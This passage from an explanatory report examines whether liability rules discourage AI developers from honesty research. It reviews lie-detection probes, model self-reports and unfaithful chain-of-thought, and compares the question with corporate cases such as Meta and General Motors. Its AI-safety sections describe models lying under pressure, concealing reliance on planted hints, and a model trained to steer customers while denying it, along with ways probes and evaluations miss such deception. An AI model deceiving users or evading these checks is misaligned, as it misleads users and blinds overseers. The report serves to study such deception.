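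A clean audit therefore provides only mild reassurance. The chatbot company's managers put the chance of a fault at 30 percent. If an audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 15 percent with the most effective tool and about 22 percent with conversation alone.

### Asking the model whether it lied

OpenAI experimented in late 2025 with training models to report their own misconduct. Even without such training, a model's account of its own honesty is informative. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it in a neutral follow-up whether it had told the truth, and its reply matched their own label 84 percent of the time.

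A developer can learn something even when a model denies having lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with the probability of a denial. Across the eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of one of their best probes. It requires no trained classifier, so a company can hardly claim that it was too expensive to try.

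False confessions are the main drawback. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed to them 17.5 to 20 percent of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5 percent. If a model made false confessions about 20 percent of its honest statements, scanning 10 million of them would produce about two million.

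These confessions could be especially awkward in court because any juror can understand a printout in which the chatbot admits to lying about a drug, whether or not the admission is true. A probe's score needs an expert witness to explain it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs of a lie. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this written reasoning often fails to reflect how the model reached its answer. In one experiment they review, researchers included the answer to a question in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually adopted it, but Claude acknowledged doing so only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like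 a derivation, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. Still, the medical chatbot could write a paragraph about liver enzymes when what the user evidently hoped to hear had determined its answer. An admission in the reasoning ("the user wants to hear that these are different") is strong evidence that the model knew its answer was false, but the absence of an admission is weak evidence of honesty. A judge model that read the reasoning was the best of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on their trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did better partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

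### Models that nobody can read

Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that honesty rules give developers a reason to build a "minimally interpretable system", whose beliefs nobody can check. Developers can also produce such a system without meaning to. If a model earns more reward in training by lying, and an honesty check penalizes only the lies it detects, training may favor models that are hard to interpret.

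One remedy is for inspectors to certify only systems whose honesty they can verify. Evans and colleagues think this is promising but worry that certification might be so costly and restrictive that few developers would take part. It may also be unclear what inspectors should examine. A company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what other staff know to be false, and a network of AI systems could do the same. Suppose the chatbot company used one model to look up drug facts, a second to summarize them and a third to rewrite the summary in a friendlier tone. If the summary left out a warning, the third model could sincerely tell users that a drug was safe. The product would then mislead people, even though all three models might pass an honesty evaluation.

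It would be hard to prove that a developer chose an opaque model on purpose, because models are opaque by default. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms a model learns. Some researchers build models that are interpretable by design, but it isn't suspicious for a company to use an ordinary model instead.

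The argument is weaker than it was in 2021, because a probe can detect a lie even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it, and this seems to get easier as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 models, and all four worked better on more capable models, at least when the models had been told to lie. A developer that wanted an unreadable model might therefore have to take a deliberate step, such as training it to evade probes, and engineers would probably notice. Written reasoning is easier to make unreliable, and a developer can do it by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues report numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning of leading models.

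### Falsehoods that a model believes

A model can also get around an honesty check by believing the convenient falsehood, and this doesn't require bad intentions either. If training rewards both honesty and stating the falsehood, a model can earn both rewards only by coming to believe it, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A developer that induced the belief deliberately could use the model where the belief misled users the most and interfered least with the model's performance, or perhaps switch the belief on only when needed.

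Suppose the chatbot company runs the MASK procedure, gets a bad result and retrains the chatbot until the lies disappear. The chatbot may now tell everyone that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, or it may tell everyone, even people who ask neutrally, that they are different. The honesty score is perfect in both cases, but the second chatbot is more dangerous than the original, which gave the right answer to users with no preference. The company can tell the two apart by comparing the neutral answers with the facts, which MASK does separately to measure accuracy.

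In a less complete form of delusion, the chatbot learns to recite the falsehood when asked about it directly but still relies on the truth elsewhere. The question about the two 500 mg tablets could reveal this, because a chatbot that answers that the person has taken 1,000 mg of acetaminophen still represents Tylenol as acetaminophen. An honesty evaluation with only direct questions would miss this.

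A developer that deliberately trains a model to hold a false belief gets little protection from a rule that depends on what the developer knows, because its staff know the truth. The harder case is a company whose training produces the false belief by accident. The model believes what it says, so an honesty evaluation finds nothing, and the model can give false advice without anyone at the company knowing.

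### Choosing tests that find little

A developer can test its model and still stay ignorant, by choosing a test that is unlikely to find the fault. One of the hidden behaviors in *AuditBench* was excessive deference to users, which is close to what the chatbot company's engineer suspects. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 41 using transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program that holds long conversations with a model. But the same transcripts reduced its successes on a behavior related to animal welfare from 60 to 37. No tool is best for every behavior, so a company that picks the wrong one may have made an honest mistake.

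The same is largely true of probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. They advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe that matches it. A company that already had the engineer's warning would find it hard to justify using a probe designed for something else.

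A developer also chooses the threshold at which a probe flags a turn. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught 57 percent of falsifications when the threshold flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent when it flagged 1 percent. A manager would have a good reason to ask for fewer false alarms, since each one takes up an engineer's time, but the company would then find only a third as many falsifications.

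A good probe can stop working when its model is trained further. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study of four models in which probes' average AUROC outside their original subject area fell to 0.376 after further training that did not target the probes. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only on compliant behavior could score near zero, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive behavior scored perfectly. A developer that retrains its chatbot every month without refitting its probe may keep getting reassuring but meaningless results.

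What a developer learns also depends on which situations it tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with customers on the free plan. Their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, with a 2 percent false alarm rate. But when the model gave the same denial to free customers, the probe flagged it only 2 percent of the time, perhaps because the model didn't represent itself as having the goal in that setting. If the medical chatbot misleads only anxious users, tests written as if by a calm pharmacist will probably miss it.

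A company could also point to a test in which models happen to do better by being honest. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised someone whose interests differed from their own. Without a hint, they typically reported the true value plus a fixed amount reflecting their bias, so a recipient who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value. When given a hint, the strongest models could work out a vaguer, more strategic way to communicate, but it usually left them worse off. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show what the models would do if they benefited from being vague, as a chatbot that depends on users' ratings might.

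### Records and the people who see them

Later investigations depend on what a company keeps. *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through a smaller model and applied its probe to the smaller model's activity. Saved conversations can therefore be enough for some kinds of probing years afterward. To examine what the original chatbot represented, an investigator would also need the version of the model that was running at the time. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days and discards old versions of its model makes both kinds of investigation impossible. It may have good reasons, such as privacy and storage costs.

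A company can also run a probe on every conversation and keep almost none of the results. If it records only the number of flags each day, it can estimate how often its chatbot states known falsehoods, but it cannot identify the statements or warn the users who received them. Saving the flagged statements by subject would cost little more, but it would give the company the specific knowledge that a knowledge-based rule penalizes, instead of only general knowledge.

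The people who could act on a finding may never receive it in a form they understand. Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that interpretability methods produce findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when a developer trying to fix a fault needs something more specific and readable. Somebody also has to translate findings for doctors and policymakers, who need different explanations. An engineer at the chatbot company might report that a probe's average score had risen from 0.2 to 0.6 on one group of prompts. The managers could read this and still not know what is wrong unless somebody adds that the prompts are about painkillers and that patients may be taking double doses.

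Outsiders can rarely supply the missing explanation. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activity, which companies with proprietary models usually don't share. An outside researcher can still question the chatbot and might catch it contradicting itself about acetaminophen. But only the company can decide whether to look inside the model, what to save and whom to tell.

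## Have other companies avoided research that could be used against them?

Companies in other industries have long had to decide whether to study a possible danger, what to write down about it and whom to tell. A company that avoids the research doesn't learn whether the danger is real. If it does the research but avoids keeping records, it learns this and leaves little proof that it knew. If it keeps records but doesn't publish the findings, the proof stays in its files until somebody leaks it or a court orders the company to hand it over.

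Companies seldom publicly explain decisions to avoid research. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and whistleblowers, and the people who present it usually want the company to look bad. The most complete record is about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### What Meta found and didn't publish

Meta has studied its users' well-being in detail. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing the company, describes a 2019 survey in which one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. After another survey, of 22,410 users, researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". The public learned of such findings in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research to the press and Congress. Meta responded by releasing annotated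 versions of some of the leaked presentations, and one of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus".

The same brief describes a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", which roughly means losing control over how much one uses the site and suffering as a result. The researchers told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 3.1 percent of users had a severe problem and 55 percent a mild one. Meta's published research gave 3.1 percent as an "upper bound" on the share with problematic use. The school districts' lawyers call this false, and Meta's figure is hard to defend unless mild cases don't count.

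In these examples, Meta did the research and kept the records but avoided publishing the findings. Fear of liability may have been a reason, but the findings would have been embarrassing even if nobody could sue.

Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that would randomly assign people either to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month or to carry on as usual. In a pilot with the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta halted the project after the pilot, in 2020, and never published the result.

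Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the method was flawed. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said that the pilot was meant to show whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that they couldn't. This difficulty is real, since people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

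It is less clear why Meta stopped instead of trying a better design, such as asking participants beforehand what they expected. Some people inside the company doubted the official explanation. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether Meta could attribute the whole effect to media coverage, and a researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

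Meta avoided further research by stopping Project Mercury, and it said nothing publicly about the pilot. But the evidence that it did so because of liability is weak. The tobacco remark was about how Meta would look, and the districts' lawyers quote no document linking the decision to lawsuits in their account of the project, though one would have helped their case.

### Lawyers in the research process

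Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied its virtual reality products, described how legal risk shaped research there in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). He says company lawyers reviewed research on "sensitive" subjects at every stage. They told him he couldn't run some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have knowledge of the data. They made him redesign others to collect less incriminating data, ruled out certain analyses, and decided which colleagues could see his reports. He says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers edited the results in every report he published after Haugen's leak.

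One of his studies found that virtual reality experiences had caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. A company lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected that this would make it harder to prevent the harm, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

Sattizahn also says that Meta erased data from an interview with a mother about sexual harm to a child under 13. A Meta spokesperson said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from young children without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replies that the researchers hadn't questioned the child or collected identifying information, and that in any case the mother had consented.

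If Sattizahn's account is accurate, Meta avoided both research and records, mainly to limit its legal exposure. He and his colleagues understood the purpose to be deniability. Meta disputes the account. It denied that lawyers could reject projects or edit results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. That number doesn't disprove his account, because a company can run many studies without investigating harm. Six current and former employees, including Sattizahn, gave sworn statements, so the allegations don't depend on one person's memory.

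Sattizahn thinks Haugen's disclosures led Meta to restrict its research. A leak can inform the public about past findings while also giving the company a reason to produce fewer new ones.

Still, Meta continued to study sensitive subjects. In 2022 it surveyed more than a thousand mental health clinicians. In 2023, after what the school districts' brief describes as a legal dispute among senior leaders, it began following 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. Someone at the company objected to the teenager study's acronym, MYST, because it would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

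### The dispute over the lawyers' advice

Outsiders can rarely check an account like Sattizahn's, because attorney-client privilege normally keeps a lawyer's advice out of court. The crime-fraud exception removes this protection when a client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud. Some courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct.

The exception came up when the District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to teenagers. Meta had handed over four documents in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice, and then demanded them back. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related federal lawsuits. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to return them. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* notes that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers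 to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had committed misconduct.

Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. A week later Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length.

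| Documents | Williams in Washington, D.C. | Kang in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing research on teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use it | Employees discussed possible changes to the MYST proposal but didn't make them in the end |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk | Employees discussed redesigning the MYST study, and nobody advised destroying or altering evidence |
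| 4 | Lawyers gave advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits to slides, and the slides changed, but Meta kept the earlier versions |

Kang agreed that a lawyer who tells a client to destroy evidence can't expect secrecy. But Meta had confirmed that the earlier versions of the research documents still existed, and he ordered it to produce them so the plaintiffs could see what had changed. The plaintiffs could try again if those versions turned out not to exist.

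A state judge in Los Angeles took the same side three days later. In the judge's view, advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence.

The approach in the California rulings works fairly well when a lawyer changes a document, because the old draft survives. But when a lawyer persuades a researcher not to run a study, there is no earlier version to produce and the advice stays secret, so it is hard to find out why the company has no evidence.

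The main argument against Williams's ruling is that it would discourage companies from asking for legal advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, joined NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, in asking a higher court to overturn the ruling. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they argue that nearly all advice about reducing legal risk could make a company's liability harder to prove. If that were enough to remove the privilege, companies could never be sure that a conversation with a lawyer would stay private.

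The worry is reasonable and applies to research too, since a company that can't get confidential advice about a risky study may cancel it. But the brief also shows how ordinary it is to avoid creating records. Its examples of routine legal work include a guide to avoiding "the Internal Document from Hell" and a handbook suggesting that lawyers tell employees to stop writing memos about a dispute. Some of this advice is harmless. An engineer who isn't a lawyer probably shouldn't write "this is negligence" after a quick look at a problem. But the same advice could also stop an engineer from writing down a well-founded warning.

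In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene because Meta hadn't shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have the orders set aside, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. That standard is demanding, so the decision leaves Williams's ruling in place without endorsing it. A federal judge in California also ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 other documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", and Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for withheld documents.

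### How Meta's research became evidence

Meta's own research helped its opponents in court. It was part of the evidence in two trials the company lost in March 2026, which ended in verdicts of $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in Los Angeles.

Meta's internal research was used against it in a federal case brought by 29 states. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public about its products, and Meta answered that its statements were not knowingly false, partly because the science was uncertain. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the deception claims. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites an internal presentation from 2019 that called addiction "common" on Instagram. In 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he didn't believe the research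 suggested Meta's products were addictive. Without the internal research, his statement would have been much easier to defend as an honest opinion.

The trial began in August 2026 and lasted about a week. To settle the claims of 47 states, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children, including limits on daily use (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment is about one month of the company's 2025 revenue.

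The states' case depended on the contrast between what Meta had found and what it told the public. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that Meta should have done less research, but Meta could also have protected itself by publishing its findings or by not making reassuring statements. Ignorance would not have defeated every claim, because the states also accused Meta of unfair design and of collecting children's data without their parents' consent.

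### Engineers who don't read patents

Companies benefit more directly from ignorance in patent law than in cases about harm to teenagers, where liability doesn't always depend on what the company knew. A company is liable for infringing a patent even if it didn't know the patent existed, but a court can triple the damages if the infringement was willful, which normally requires knowledge of the patent.

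Many companies have told their engineers not to read other companies' patents, because knowing about a patent can expose a company to triple damages for willful infringement. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission reported in *To Promote Innovation* (2003) that some participants in its hearings on the patent system avoided reading competitors' patents for fear of these damages. Lemley and Tangri (2003), in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, criticized the rule for producing this behavior. Inventors receive patents partly in exchange for publishing their inventions, so a rule that discourages engineers from reading patents undermines part of the reason for granting them.

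This counts as avoiding research if reading is research, and liability is plainly a cause, because the people involved gave it as their reason. It is harder to say how much difference the rule makes, because patents are long and badly written, and many engineers wouldn't read them even without it.

A policy of not reading patents makes most sense when reading them is unlikely to settle anything. An engineer in a crowded field could find dozens of patents that might cover a product without being able to tell whether any of them does. The search would then create evidence that the company knew about the patents while giving it very little useful guidance. Patent owners can invoke willful blindness, as SEB did successfully in *Global-Tech*, but a general policy of reading no patents usually doesn't qualify, because the company adopts it before suspecting that it infringes a particular patent.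 Similarly, a company that decides not to build any testing capacity usually does so before it suspects a specific problem.

### Websites that would rather not know a user's age

American children's privacy law also makes some companies' duties depend on what they know. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), websites aimed at children must notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Other websites must do so only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance does not require them to investigate their users' ages. A general website that asks for users' ages may therefore take on an expensive obligation that it might have avoided by not asking.

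An internal Meta memo from 2020, quoted in the federal court's June 2026 order, describes almost the same incentive. Its author wrote that Meta had given low priority to enforcing its ban on users under 13 because "COPPA compliance is at risk when we sit on knowledge" of them, and that this "incentivizes not knowing". The author recommended more enforcement.

The dispute was about information Meta already had. Users can link their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta can also predict that separate accounts belong to the same person. When Meta disabled an account because its owner seemed to be under 13, it didn't always act against the linked ones. The states called this willful blindness. Meta replied that parents often link their accounts to their children's and that its predictions were only probabilities. Even users who changed their stated age to under 13 were often not children.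 According to one employee, 70 percent of such accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, and their owners wanted Meta to delete the evidence.

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should decide who was right, but the settlement ended the trial before a verdict. The memo is still the best evidence in the Meta case that a knowledge-based rule can discourage a company from learning something. It is a slightly unusual example of avoiding research, because the company only had to combine facts it already had.

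Liability probably wasn't the only cause. Sattizahn says a research director told him that more accurate age data would force Meta to remove many accounts, which would reduce the time people spent on its products. Technical difficulty seems to have mattered less. After Arkansas passed a law requiring age verification, Meta built a tool that was "ready for launch", according to the school districts' brief, but put it on hold when the law changed.

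### Chemicals that nobody tested

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wagner argued that American injury law rewards chemical makers for not testing their products. People who sue over an illness have to prove that the chemical caused it, and they usually need toxicity studies to do so. The manufacturer is in the best position to run those studies, but without the results, a lawsuit may have no chance of succeeding. The incentive not to test therefore has little to do with whether the company knew of a danger. In the earlier model of the chatbot company, Wagner's case corresponds to past liability that victims can prove only with the company's own test.

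In 1998 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency looked for basic toxicity data on chemicals that American companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found a full set for only 7 percent of them and none for 43 percent.

These figures fit Wagner's argument but don't prove it. The agency counted publicly available data, so some companies may have run tests and kept the results private, which would mean they avoided publication, not research. Testing also costs money, and American law at the time didn't generally require it before a chemical went on sale, so a manufacturer might have skipped the tests even if nobody could sue. Wagner gives a good reason to think that liability contributed to the ignorance, but measuring how much would require comparing companies that face different liability rules.

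### Meetings without notes at General Motors

General Motors sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering, and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first noticed problems with the switch. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

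General Motors hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate its ignition switch recalls. In his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014), Valukas wrote that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In its training materials, GM also told employees to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

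Employees at General Motors avoided keeping records, probably for fear of liability, although what they believed about the lawyers may not match what the lawyers told them. The company didn't refuse to investigate, since its engineers looked into the stalling cars several times. For years they treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they hadn't understood that the airbags might not inflate when the ignition was off. Valukas also blamed a series of committees in which nobody took responsibility for a decision.

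Missing notes can still make this kind of failure worse. A new investigator who finds no record of earlier discussions may have to start again and may miss a connection that somebody else had already noticed. A company that only wants to avoid leaving evidence of what it knows may therefore lose that knowledge.

### Ignorance in the laboratory

Case studies can't show what a company would have done if nobody could sue it. Experiments on what economists call strategic ignorance come closer to showing this, because the participants face no lawsuits.

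The best-known experiment is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In the basic version, one participant, the "dictator", could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictators still knew that they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but they didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 14 of 32 didn't. When the payments were the same as before, only 6 of 16 dictators (38 percent) chose the equal split, compared with 74 percent in the basic version.

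The effect was similar but smaller in later experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the experimenters informed everyone.

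These experiments show people avoiding information when liability can't be the cause. The participants presumably wanted to keep the extra money without feeling selfish. Managers may have a similar motive, so companies would probably still avoid some research even if the law stopped rewarding ignorance. The comparison is limited because the participants made small, mostly anonymous decisions on their own, whereas companies make large ones through committees and lawyers.

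Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who received the same information automatically. This suggests that generous people are more willing to find out. If companies are similar, those that volunteer to test their products will tend to be most willing to fix them, so their good record will be weak evidence about companies that don't test.

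In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) brought something like liability back into the experiment by letting a third participant see the dictator's choice and its result, then punish the dictator. Dictators who caused an unfair result after choosing not to look received less punishment than those who caused it knowingly. Under the equal culpability thesis, both deserve the same punishment, but these participants treated ignorance as a partial excuse without any legal rule requiring it.

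## Are AI developers avoiding such research?

There doesn't seem to be a public case of an AI developer canceling an honesty evaluation because it feared a lawsuit. Nor has anyone produced an AI company's equivalent of the Meta memo about not wanting to know users' ages. This is only weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding such research, because the public knew just as little about Meta's research until Frances Haugen leaked it and plaintiffs obtained more in court. Outsiders can see AI companies running hurried tests, arguing about publishing, and doing a fair amount of research that makes their own products look bad.

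### What would count as evidence

Evidence of deterrence must show that a developer did less research than it otherwise would have, or hid or deleted more of what it found, partly because it feared liability. A drop in research proves little by itself, because AI companies drop research for many reasons. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces. A plaintiff's lawyer could describe this as the company choosing not to learn what its models represent, even though the team published a different reason, that simple probes had done better at detecting users' harmful intent.

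The best evidence of motive is a document or a witness. Without either, the details of a decision can make one motive more likely than another.

| What an outsider sees | Points to fear of liability | Points to another motive |
|---|---|---|
| A canceled or narrowed honesty test | The test was cheap, and the company dropped it soon after a warning | The test would have delayed a release, and the company cut other tests too |
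| An unpublished finding | The finding concerned injured users | The finding would have helped rivals or annoyed politicians |
| Deleted records | The company deleted worrying results and kept dull ones | The company deleted everything of the same age |
| Lawyers' edits to a report | The lawyers removed evidence of harm | The lawyers removed trade secrets or personal data |

These signs can mislead. A lawyer may recommend a routine deletion schedule because it looks innocent, and a manager short of time may be glad to skip the one test that also worries the lawyers.

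### Predictions after Meta's losses

Meta lost two trials in March 2026, partly because of its own research. In *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly summarizes a CNBC report on the verdicts and warns that legal risk may make some leaders less willing to support work that could expose harm to users. Eberly names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies that study how their models behave. The prediction is plausible, but Eberly doesn't identify any company that cut research because of the verdicts.

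Eberly also reports researchers' concern that AI companies concentrate on technical questions about their models and give less attention to the models' effects on people, especially children. Deterrence would produce this pattern, because a study showing that a chatbot had injured 200 users would help a plaintiff far more than one showing that a model lies in an artificial test. But the pattern has more ordinary explanations too. An engineer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, whereas following real users for months requires their consent, a lot of money and some clinical expertise. Research on a model also helps the company build the next one.

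Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quotes the opposite prediction, that companies would reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understood them. That would be a sensible response to a negligence verdict.

AI companies have particular reason to worry about negligence suits. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, explains that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, probably doesn't cover AI models, because they create their own content. Their developers could therefore face ordinary negligence and product liability claims. Ignorance is a poor defense to such claims, but written records can still make them easier to prove, and Olson expects records of internal warnings and testing to influence judges and juries. A company's lawyers could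 reasonably conclude that it should test more, or that it should keep fewer records.

### Speed and reputation at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers for safety evaluations from months for an earlier model to days for some newer ones. The people who described the change blamed pressure to release models quickly, which is a commercial motive rather than a wish to avoid learning what the tests would find.

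Delay can easily be the largest cost of a test. In the earlier example, strict liability made testing $6.5 million cheaper for the chatbot company than not testing. But if a three-week launch delay would lose the company $10 million of business, it would skip the test even under strict liability, without any advice from its lawyers. Users would be no safer than if managers had canceled the test to preserve deniability.

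The law may still influence a decision like this one. A company that expected to pay in full for every injury would have more reason to accept a delay. So some companies may rush testing because liability is too weak, and that problem calls for a different remedy than a fear of creating evidence does.

OpenAI has also had disputes over what its researchers may publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about releasing negative findings from its economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. One of them, data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head reported to the company's chief global affairs officer, who is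 known for political damage control.

If the account is right, OpenAI restricted publication, though probably not to avoid liability. A forecast that AI will eliminate jobs gives people little basis to sue, but it could reduce the company's support among politicians and the public. Changing the rules on knowing falsehood would do little to remedy this sort of avoidance.

Earlier episodes at OpenAI fit the same explanation. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that people reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on the topics he cared about. Fortune (2024) noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. heise online's *FAIR* relays a report that researchers at one of Meta's AI laboratories also had to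 go through additional reviews before publishing, but gives no legal reason for them.

OpenAI has since set up a program for outside economists, which OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* describes as a home for bold and independent work. If those economists publish findings the company didn't want published, that will be good evidence against the complaints.

### Investigators whose findings disappear

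In cybersecurity, there is direct evidence that lawyers discourage companies from recording what they learn. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that companies bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, even though sharing them could prevent further incidents. Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI will be an exception.

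Their main source is Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which examines why lawyers now run the response to many data breaches. One reason is that lawyers are supposed to be able to keep investigators' findings confidential. The study draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Some lawyers said they had explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's published advice to clients, which includes limiting who sees an investigator's report and considering having no report.

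This evidence shows both of the things it needs to, that companies recorded less and that their own lawyers gave the reason. It also supports Ramakrishnan's concern that a negligence rule can make ignorance attractive.

The practice could spread to AI fairly directly. After a cyberattack, an insured company calls a hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer, known as a "breach coach", who hires the technical investigators. Trout and colleagues think insurers can copy much of this arrangement when an AI system causes harm. The same lawyers might then give the same advice about written reports. Their report has many contributors, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse everything in it. It contains no example of an AI developer suppressing a finding.

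The analogy is closest when something has already gone wrong and victims are likely to sue. An honesty evaluation before launch is more like a routine security assessment. The interviews suggest that lawyers interfere with routine assessments too, but a developer with no injured users has less to fear from a bad result.

### What developers publish about their own models

Leading developers publish a good deal about their models' dishonesty, much of it in system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model and what it found. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1 percent of the model's reasoned responses to typical ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8 percent for an earlier model. A company that wanted to be able to claim ignorance would be unlikely to measure this rate or publish it.

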